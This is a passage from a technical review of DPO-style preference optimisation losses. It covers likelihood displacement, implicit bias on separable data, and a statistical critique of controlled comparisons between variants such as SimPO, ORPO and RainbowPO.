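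Razin and colleagues observed this in OLMo-1B, a small open model. They trained it with DPO on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose. IPO gave similar results, which fits the argument that the loss curve does not determine the direction.

Displacement is harmless if the probability goes to equally good responses, but it did not in their safety experiment. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests to others, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. To find the pairs responsible, they added up the hidden states over each response's tokens, giving H+ and H−, and computed

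H+·H− − ‖H+‖²

This has the same form as the condition for L+ to fall, with hidden states in place of gradients. Removing the pairs with high scores prevented the drop in refusals more effectively than adding a supervised term.

#### Work since 2025

*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that displacement occurs on test data as well as on the training pairs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links displacement to earlier findings that DPO tends to worsen performance on mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct, so probability lost by a correct response is likely to go to wrong ones.

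Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, study where probability goes when training pushes down the dispreferred response. In their simplified model, which has a fixed hidden state, this push alone raises the logit of every other response in proportion to that response's probability. Suppose three responses have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. After a step of size 1 that pushes down the third, the probabilities are 71%, 26% and 3%. The second response also loses probability, because the first response's logit rose more.

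This model leaves out DPO's upward push on the preferred response. When the two responses are single tokens that follow the same text, that push exactly cancels the effect on the other responses' logits. The effect matters more in longer responses, where the tokens follow different text.

Luo and colleagues counteract it by computing each gradient at a slightly perturbed output layer. They report that preferred responses became more likely in runs on GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B with a related method, which perturbs all the weights and requires more computation. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead changes the objective, by replacing the KL divergence from which DPO derives its score.

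### The solution that training approaches

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, tracked displacement over an unusually long run, training GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs for 1,000 epochs. The average log-probability fell from −247 to −308 for preferred responses and from −259 to −437 for dispreferred ones, so the gap grew from 12 to 129.

With one label per pair, DPO's loss keeps falling as the margins grow. Many different policies can rank every training pair correctly, and the loss does not determine which of these policies the optimiser moves towards. An optimiser's tendency to favour one of them is called its implicit bias.

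*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) contains the main theorem. For preference pairs, it concerns a linear score w·φ(y), where φ(y) is a fixed list of features of the response and w is a vector of trainable weights. A pair's margin is w·x, where x = φ(y+) − φ(y−). The data are separable if some w gives every pair a positive margin.

Suppose the loss also approaches zero exponentially as margins grow, as the logistic and exponential losses do. Gradient descent then makes w grow without limit, while its direction approaches the maximum-margin direction, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given length of w. This happens because a pair's gradient shrinks exponentially as its margin grows, so the pairs with the smallest margins eventually dominate the updates. The value of β affects how fast the direction converges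 but not the limiting direction.

Training on a loss with a finite target ends at a different w. If some w meets every target exactly, gradient descent on the squared loss, starting from zero, converges to the shortest such w. With the hinge loss, w stops changing once every margin has reached 1.

Two training pairs are enough to show the difference. Let their feature differences be (1, 0) and (3, 1), and let training start from w = 0 with very small steps. The last column gives the margin on a new pair with the feature difference (1, 1):

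| Loss | Final w | Training margins | Margin on the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| logistic, exponential | grows, approaching the direction (1, 0) | grow without limit, approaching a ratio of 1 to 3 | positive |
| hinge | (1, 0.08) | 1 and 3.08 | 1.08 |
| squared | (1, −2) | 1 and 1 | −1 |

The models trained with the four losses all rank both training pairs correctly, but the squared-loss model reverses the order of the new pair. It needs a negative weight on the second feature to bring the second training margin down to 1.

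#### How far the theorem is from fine-tuning

Language-model fine-tuning departs from the theorem's assumptions in several ways. If annotators disagree about the same pair, the data are not separable. The theorem also requires the score to be linear in the trainable weights, with no separate constant term. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends the result to linear networks of any depth, but a transformer is not a linear network. The paper also extends the result to losses that approach zero faster than any polynomial, and shows that it fails for losses that approach zero more slowly. Soudry and colleagues point out that adaptive optimisers such as Adam change the implicit bias.

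Even linear models converge very slowly to the maximum-margin direction. The distance to it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it.

Sasaki and Sato apply the theorem to DPO by treating each margin as a linear function of the change in the model's parameters. The pair's features are β(g+ − g−) at the start of training. This approximation is accurate only while the parameters stay close to their starting values, but the theorem's limit requires the parameters to move infinitely far from them.

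They did find the predicted trend when they added up each pair's gradient weight over training on 1,000 pairs. The tenth of pairs with the most weight held about 11% of the total early on, and 40% to 44% after 1,000 epochs on the GPT-2 models. The other nine tenths had therefore still contributed more than half of the total, even after a run far longer than the six epochs in Kruzhilov's UltraFeedback comparison.

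## Whether the variants differ in controlled experiments

Training can proceed differently under two losses and still produce models of about the same quality. Papers that propose a new loss rarely establish whether it does, because each uses its own base model, data and settings. Two studies have trained many variants under shared conditions.

### Twenty DPO variants on school mathematics

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO with 19 variants. Every run started from Qwen 2.5 Instruct with 1.5 billion parameters, and used the same data, optimiser and learning rate. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to training problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Li trained each variant with five random seeds and measured accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. The table shows some of the results:

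| Variant | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.60 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.80 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.75 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.11 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| hinge | 49.9 | 2.43 | +0.1 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.27 | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.13 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.12 | −11.5 | < 0.0001 |

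If all 19 variants performed the same as DPO, 19 independent tests at the usual 5% level would have a 62% chance of producing at least one false positive. Li therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by 19 to give a threshold of 0.26%. No variant was significantly better than DPO by this standard, and only SimPO was significantly worse.

ORPO, which ranked highest, and AlphaPO and SimPO, which ranked lowest, all replace DPO's score. The hinge loss keeps the score and changes only the loss curve, and it performed almost the same as DPO. This similarity is expected in short training runs, because different curves applied to the same margin behave alike while margins are small. Li's settings work out to only about 150 optimiser updates per run.

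The log-odds term may contribute little to ORPO's lead. ORPO's loss also includes a supervised term, and plain supervised fine-tuning reached 54.4% in Li's main comparison, slightly above ORPO.

SimPO's result depends heavily on its settings. Li says that each variant used its published defaults, but lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO. With these values, a pair reaches the target margin only when the difference in average log-probability per token between the preferred response and the other is 5, which makes the preferred response's tokens about 148 times as likely on (geometric) average. The logistic weight on a pair falls only from 0.62 to 0.60 as this difference grows from 0 to 1, so training still gives substantial weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly. When other researchers tuned SimPO on mathematics with a larger Qwen model, the best β was 20.

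### Rankings at different model sizes

Li also compared DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO and supervised fine-tuning at up to four model sizes. GSM8K's strict scoring rule accepts an answer only in the expected format, while a lenient rule looks for the answer elsewhere in the text. Accuracy in per cent was:

| Model size and scoring | Supervised | DPO | IPO | KTO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, strict | 34.0 | 34.0 | 34.5 | 33.8 | 26.1 |
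| 1.5 billion, strict | 54.4 | 49.1 | 52.2 | 51.2 | 38.7 |
| 3 billion, strict | 18.4 | 14.4 | – | 15.3 | 6.9 |
| 7 billion, strict | 76.4 | 83.9 | 81.4 | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| 7 billion, lenient | 80.3 | 85.0 | 83.1 | 82.5 | 81.0 |

SimPO ranked last at the three smaller sizes and first at 7 billion parameters, which Li calls a complete ranking inversion. But at 7 billion, SimPO led DPO by only 26 problems under the strict rule, and under the lenient rule DPO ranked first and SimPO fourth of five. Li attributes much of the inversion to formatting.

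The 7-billion-parameter models also differed from the others in that Li trained them with LoRA. At 3 billion parameters, LoRA and full fine-tuning gave similar results, so LoRA alone probably does not explain the inversion. Formatting distorts the 3-billion results too. Before preference training, that model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the lenient one. After DPO, its lenient score fell to 42.9%, so training had made it worse at finding the right answer.

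The five methods' rankings on GSM8K did not carry over to MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, four of them and a version of GRPO scored between 26.5% and 27.0%. The standard error of a single score in that range is about 0.6 points, so the differences are too small to rank the methods.

The same version of GRPO scored 58.0% on GSM8K, 8.9 points above DPO. Li considers this a partial contradiction of *It Takes Two*, which linked GRPO to DPO. However, that paper showed only that the two methods build their updates from similar differences. GRPO also learned from responses it generated during training, while DPO used a fixed set of pairs.

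### What five seeds can detect

A non-significant result can mean that two methods perform alike, or that the experiment was too small to detect a difference. Suppose a variant's accuracy varies between seeds as much as DPO's, with a standard deviation of 2.27 points. With five runs each, the standard error of the difference between their means is 2.27 × √(2/5) ≈ 1.44 points. To be significant at the corrected threshold, the difference must be about 4.3 standard errors, or 6.2 points.

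The chance of detecting a real difference is then:

| True difference (points) | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 1 | less than 1% |
| 4 | about 17% |
| 6 | about 50% |
| 7.7 | about 80% |

These figures do not support Li's claim of 80% power to detect a 1-point difference. This design would usually fail to detect a difference the size of ORPO's observed 4.1-point lead. Without the correction for 19 tests, the 95% confidence interval for that lead runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points.

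The standard deviations are also hard to interpret. Li found that a software fault had fed the training data in the same order regardless of the seed, and 12 of the 20 variants ended with exactly the same loss in all five runs. Identical models that always choose the most likely next token should give identical answers, but every variant's accuracy varied between runs, which the preprint doesn't explain.

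After fixing the fault, Li reran DPO with three seeds and got accuracies of 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%, a standard deviation of 0.75 points. If both methods varied by only this much, five seeds would give 80% power to detect a difference of about 2.5 points. Li did not rerun the 7-billion-parameter models after the fix, so each of those results amounts to one run.

### Testing for equivalence

Showing that two methods perform alike requires a tolerance below which a difference is too small to matter. Suppose the tolerance is 1 percentage point. An equivalence test then has two null hypotheses, that the variant is at least 1 point better than DPO and that it is at least 1 point worse. Rejecting both at the 5% level supports equivalence within 1 point. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −1 and 1.

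The hinge loss had the result closest to DPO's, differing by 0.11 points (p = 0.94). The 90% confidence interval for this difference runs from about −2.7 to 2.9, so the data support equivalence within 3 points but not within 1.

Showing equivalence within 1 point takes many more runs. If the true difference is zero and both methods have a standard deviation of 2.27, about 90 seeds per method give an 80% chance of showing this. With a standard deviation of 0.75, about ten per method are enough. Researchers have to fix the tolerance before the experiment, since otherwise they could choose one just wide enough to contain the confidence interval.

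Li's conclusion that the choice of loss makes a difference of about 1 point is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. The experiment does show that, at the settings used, none of these variants gave an improvement large enough to detect reliably with five runs.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses after tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned each method's settings. They compared four pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) with four pointwise ones (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT). Pointwise losses, like those of KTO and BCO, depend on the level of each score and not only on the difference between two scores.

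The difference is easiest to see when both kinds use the same score s:

- Pairwise: −log σ(s(y+) − s(y−))
- Pointwise: −log σ(s(y+)) − log σ(−s(y−))

The second formula is BCO's loss with its reference point fixed at zero. When the score is the log-odds, the first formula is ORPO's pairwise term and the second is ASFT's.

ORPO and ASFT originally combined supervised and preference training in one stage. Gorbatovski and colleagues gave every method a separate supervised stage, removed the supervised terms from the ORPO and ASFT losses, and added a β to both. They tried at least six values of β for each method and usually several learning rates. Their experiments took about 651 GPU-days, compared with about 235 GPU-hours (10 GPU-days) for Li's.

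The paper's 2026 version reports results for several models. When Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters summarised Reddit posts, GPT-4o judged the summaries, and seven of the eight methods had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%. The eighth, ASFT, had a win rate of 87.2%. On general instructions, the same model showed no clear separation between the two groups.

When the model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the pairwise methods scored higher on Arena-Hard, at 19.0% to 21.5%, than the pointwise ones, at 13.5% to 17.3%. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this difference by comparing the gap between groups across all 70 ways of dividing the eight methods into two groups of four. The actual division gave the largest gap in favour of the pairwise group, so the p-value was 1/70, or 0.014, the smallest this test can produce.

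However, the eight losses differ in more than whether they are pairwise. Experiments that changed only this feature are more informative. They used Qwen 2.5 models trained on mathematics, and the table gives average accuracy in per cent over six benchmarks:

| Score | 7 billion, pairwise | 7 billion, pointwise | 14 billion, pairwise | 14 billion, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log-odds (ORPO and ASFT) | 29.7 | 29.0 | 32.8 | 30.8 |
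| AlphaPO's score | 29.5 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| forward-KL score | 26.7 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

The pairwise loss did better in all six comparisons, and the gap was larger for the larger model. The standard deviations were mostly between 0.1 and 0.4 points, but they appear to come from sampling answers from the same trained models with four different seeds, so the spread between separate training runs could be larger.

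#### Same order, different accuracy

Two losses with the same ranking order also performed differently in these experiments. The forward-KL score, −β · π_ref(y | x)/π_θ(y | x), rises whenever the log-ratio rises, so a pairwise loss on this score has the same order as DPO. But with the 14-billion-parameter model, DPO reached 32.8%, 4.4 points more than the pairwise forward-KL loss. Part of this gap may come from tuning, because the forward-KL runs at this size used only one learning rate, while DPO's was chosen from four.

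DPO and ORPO can rank a pair in opposite orders, but their average accuracies at 14 billion parameters were 32.78% and 32.77%. AlphaPO's score is an increasing function of SimPO's, so it ranks pairs in the same order as SimPO without the target margin. Their accuracies were also close, at 31.6% and 31.5%. Whether two losses ranked pairs in the same order therefore did not predict whether their accuracies were close.

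#### What changed between versions

The first version, from February 2025, already concluded that whether a loss is pairwise or pointwise matters more than which score it uses. According to one of its theorems, the gradients of IPO, SimPO, NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero all come to point in the same direction as DPO's as β approaches zero. This does not hold for SimPO when the two responses differ in length, because SimPO divides each response's gradient by that response's length.

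Gorbatovski and colleagues inferred that these methods should perform similarly when β is small. But in their experiments with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the pairwise and pointwise groups still performed differently, even though the best β was only 0.003 for DPO and 0.0003 for NCA. The theorem describes a fixed policy, whereas during training, log-ratios can grow until β times the log-ratio is no longer negligible, and the methods' gradients then differ.

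The 2026 version drops these theorems and adds experiments on Mistral and Qwen models. It attributes the gap to how the losses treat differences between prompts. A pairwise loss doesn't change when both scores for a prompt rise by the same amount, but a pointwise loss does. Pointwise training may therefore use some of a model's capacity to adjust the general level of scores for each prompt, leaving less for ranking responses.

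The researchers tested this explanation on small neural networks with one to eight hidden units. They added 0.9 to the quality of both responses on half the prompts. With this change, pairwise losses ranked more pairs correctly than the other losses in networks with about three hidden units, but all the losses did equally well in networks with more than four. Without the change, all the losses had the same accuracy at every size.

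Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude from this that the choice of loss matters mainly at intermediate difficulty, when a model can learn some of the task but not all of it. The toy experiment supports the mechanism. Whether it applies to language models is less certain, because the team had no measure of difficulty independent of the results. They classed summarisation as easy and instruction-following with the smaller Llama as hard, and the two kinds of loss performed similarly on both.

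### The gains reported for RainbowPO and SimPO

Some comparisons find sizeable gains over DPO. Zhao and colleagues broke DPO variants down into seven design choices: length normalisation, loss curve, target margin, reference policy, scaling of individual pairs, sampling of training responses, and a supervised term. Their method, RainbowPO, combines the choices that helped in their tests.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own responses to UltraFeedback prompts. For each prompt, a reward model picked the best and worst of five responses to form a preference pair. The evaluation was AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 questions, with GPT-4 Turbo as the main judge. Length-adjusted win rates rose as they added each change to DPO:

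| Method | Win rate (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.9 | – |
| + length normalisation | 44.3 | 2.4 |
| + mixed reference policy | 47.5 | 3.2 |
| + adjusted learning-rate warm-up | 48.5 | 1.1 |
| + scaling of individual pairs | 51.7 | 3.1 |

The warm-up adjustment changes the optimiser's schedule but not the loss. The scaling factor multiplies DPO's margin by a positive number that depends on how uncertain the reference policy is about the two responses. This preserves the margin's sign, so if the gain is real, it comes from a change that does not affect how the two responses are ranked.

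Mixing the reference policy lowered DPO's win rate by 1.7 points on its own, but raised it by 3.2 points when combined with length normalisation. A squared loss curve, an extra target margin and a supervised term all failed to improve the length-adjusted win rate.

Zhao and colleagues also provide an independent test of SimPO, which Meng and colleagues had presented as an improvement on DPO. They used Llama-3-70B-Instruct as a second judge. The following table gives differences in win rate, in percentage points:

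| Comparison | GPT-4, length-adjusted | GPT-4, unadjusted | Llama, length-adjusted | Llama, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO minus DPO, one epoch | +10.0 | +3.8 | +6.5 | +0.2 |
| SimPO minus DPO, three epochs | +4.8 | +0.6 | +0.8 | −1.7 |
| RainbowPO minus DPO, three epochs | +8.0 | +4.0 | +3.8 | +1.5 |
| RainbowPO minus SimPO, three epochs | +3.3 | +3.4 | +3.0 | +3.2 |

SimPO's advantage depends on the judge, the length adjustment and the amount of training. The length adjustment estimates how often the judge would prefer a model's answer if it were as long as the baseline's. This adjustment favours SimPO because its answers were shorter than DPO's. RainbowPO's advantage over SimPO after three epochs is much more consistent, at about 3 points on every measure. After one epoch, it was only 0.1 points on the main measure, and the Llama judge slightly favoured SimPO on the length-adjusted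 win rate and RainbowPO on the unadjusted one.

#### Tuning budgets and noise

The three-epoch comparisons use versions of DPO and SimPO that Zhao and colleagues had tuned further. The extra tuning raised DPO's win rate from 41.9% to 43.7%, which reduced RainbowPO's apparent 9.8-point gain by 1.8 points.

Zhao and colleagues tuned RainbowPO in stages. At each stage, they searched mainly over the new component's setting and kept the others fixed. This takes fewer runs than searching every combination, but the final method still went through several rounds of selection. They also chose settings using AlpacaEval 2 results, so the reported scores come from the same benchmark that guided the choices.

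Selection of this kind favours the method that is tried with more settings. Suppose all settings of a method are equally good and each measured win rate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. On average, the best-scoring of five settings will look 0.9 points better than it is, and the best-scoring of twenty will look 1.5 points better. This could explain a gap of 1 point between methods, but not a gap of 8 points.

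Zhao and colleagues report errors of about 0.8 points for length-adjusted win rates, roughly what one would expect with only 805 questions. They report no spread across training seeds in their results tables. The two judges don't provide independent replications, because both score the same trained models.

### How a loss gets credit for something else

These studies show how researchers can attribute a gain to the wrong cause. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison of training stages, one-stage ORPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 23.4% for DPO. After a separate supervised stage, ORPO's pairwise term alone reached 24.1%. The original 8.6-point deficit came mostly from the training stages, but anyone comparing only the original recipes would have attributed it to the log-odds loss.

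The effect of β can be even larger. Tuning it raised ASFT's win rate on summarisation by 43.4 points over β = 1, far more than the tuned methods differed from one another. β also changes the size of the updates, so giving every method the same β does not make a comparison fair. The best value for the 8-billion-parameter model on general instructions was 0.003 for DPO and 1 for SimPO.

Baselines often underperform because researchers don't yet know their best settings. Nathan Lambert recounts in his online introduction to RLHF that DPO caught on only after researchers had found suitable data and surprisingly low learning rates for it. Developers of a new method have more reason to search thoroughly for its best settings than for DPO's.

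In Zhao and colleagues' one-epoch comparison, ORPO had a win rate of 22.91%, compared with 22.92% for the starting model before training. Gorbatovski and colleagues found ORPO competitive with DPO after they moved its supervised term to a separate stage and tuned β. The two studies used different models and data, but the contrast suggests that Zhao and colleagues' result is weak evidence about the pairwise part of ORPO's loss.

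Changing the training data can also improve results, even when the loss stays the same. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps DPO's loss but changes which pairs it trains on. At the start of training, it favours pairs whose responses differ widely on an external score of how well each suits the user. The paper reports better personalised writing than with standard DPO variants. If a new loss comes with a new way of choosing pairs, researchers have to train DPO on the same pairs before they can attribute any gain to the loss.

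Duplicate proposals waste experiments and make chance findings more likely. If twenty groups each use a two-sided 5% test to compare DPO with a variant that is no better, there is a 40% chance that at least one finds a significant improvement. If only successful variants get published, readers see that improvement but not the unsuccessful tests. Knowing that two losses are identical would also be useful, because any difference between their results measures the noise in the experiment.

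### What a claim of a new objective should report

A paper that proposes a new objective should make two claims separately: that the formula differs from earlier ones, and that the difference improves the trained model. For the formula, it should state:

- the score, the loss curve and any pair weights, each written separately, along with any terms outside the pairwise loss;
- either a reduction to an existing objective or a witness that rules one out, with the relation it concerns (identical loss, same margin, same order or same optimum).

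Opal's hash could serve as a short label for the formula, provided that someone has checked the formula behind it.

For the experiment, it should state:

- the data, training stages and number of settings tried for each method, including the baseline, and which benchmark guided the choice;
- the number of training seeds and the results of every run;
- a superiority test if the claim is that the new method is better, or an equivalence test with a tolerance fixed in advance if the claim is that it performs as well at lower cost.

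SimPO is a useful case because several groups have tested it. Its score is β times the average log-probability per token. It uses a logistic loss curve with a shift of γ, gives every pair a weight of 1, and has no supervised term.

The earlier 10-token and 16-token responses, with log-probabilities of −20 and −24, show that SimPO and DPO can rank responses differently. If the reference policy gives both a log-probability of −30, DPO's margin for the shorter response over the longer one is 0.4 at β = 0.1. SimPO's margin is −1.0 at β = 2, with γ treated as part of the loss curve rather than the margin. SimPO is therefore a new objective relative to DPO, but less so relative to ORPO, whose pairwise term always ranks responses in the same order as SimPO's score.

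The experimental claim is harder to settle. Li used five seeds but did not tune SimPO's β. Gorbatovski and colleagues did tune it, but with the 8-billion-parameter model they tried seven settings for SimPO, compared with 18 for DPO. The SimPO settings drew on recommendations from its developers, which partly makes up for the smaller search.

On Arena-Hard, SimPO scored 21.5% and DPO scored 19.0%. If the published error margins of about 1.9 points are independent 95% intervals, the 95% interval for the difference is about −0.2 to 5.2 points. It includes zero, so the result doesn't show that SimPO is better. The 90% interval is about 0.2 to 4.8 points, so an equivalence test with a tolerance of 3 points would also fail. On mathematics with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, DPO was ahead by 1.3 points. To tell whether one method is better or the two are equivalent on either task, someone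 would have to train both several times at their tuned settings.
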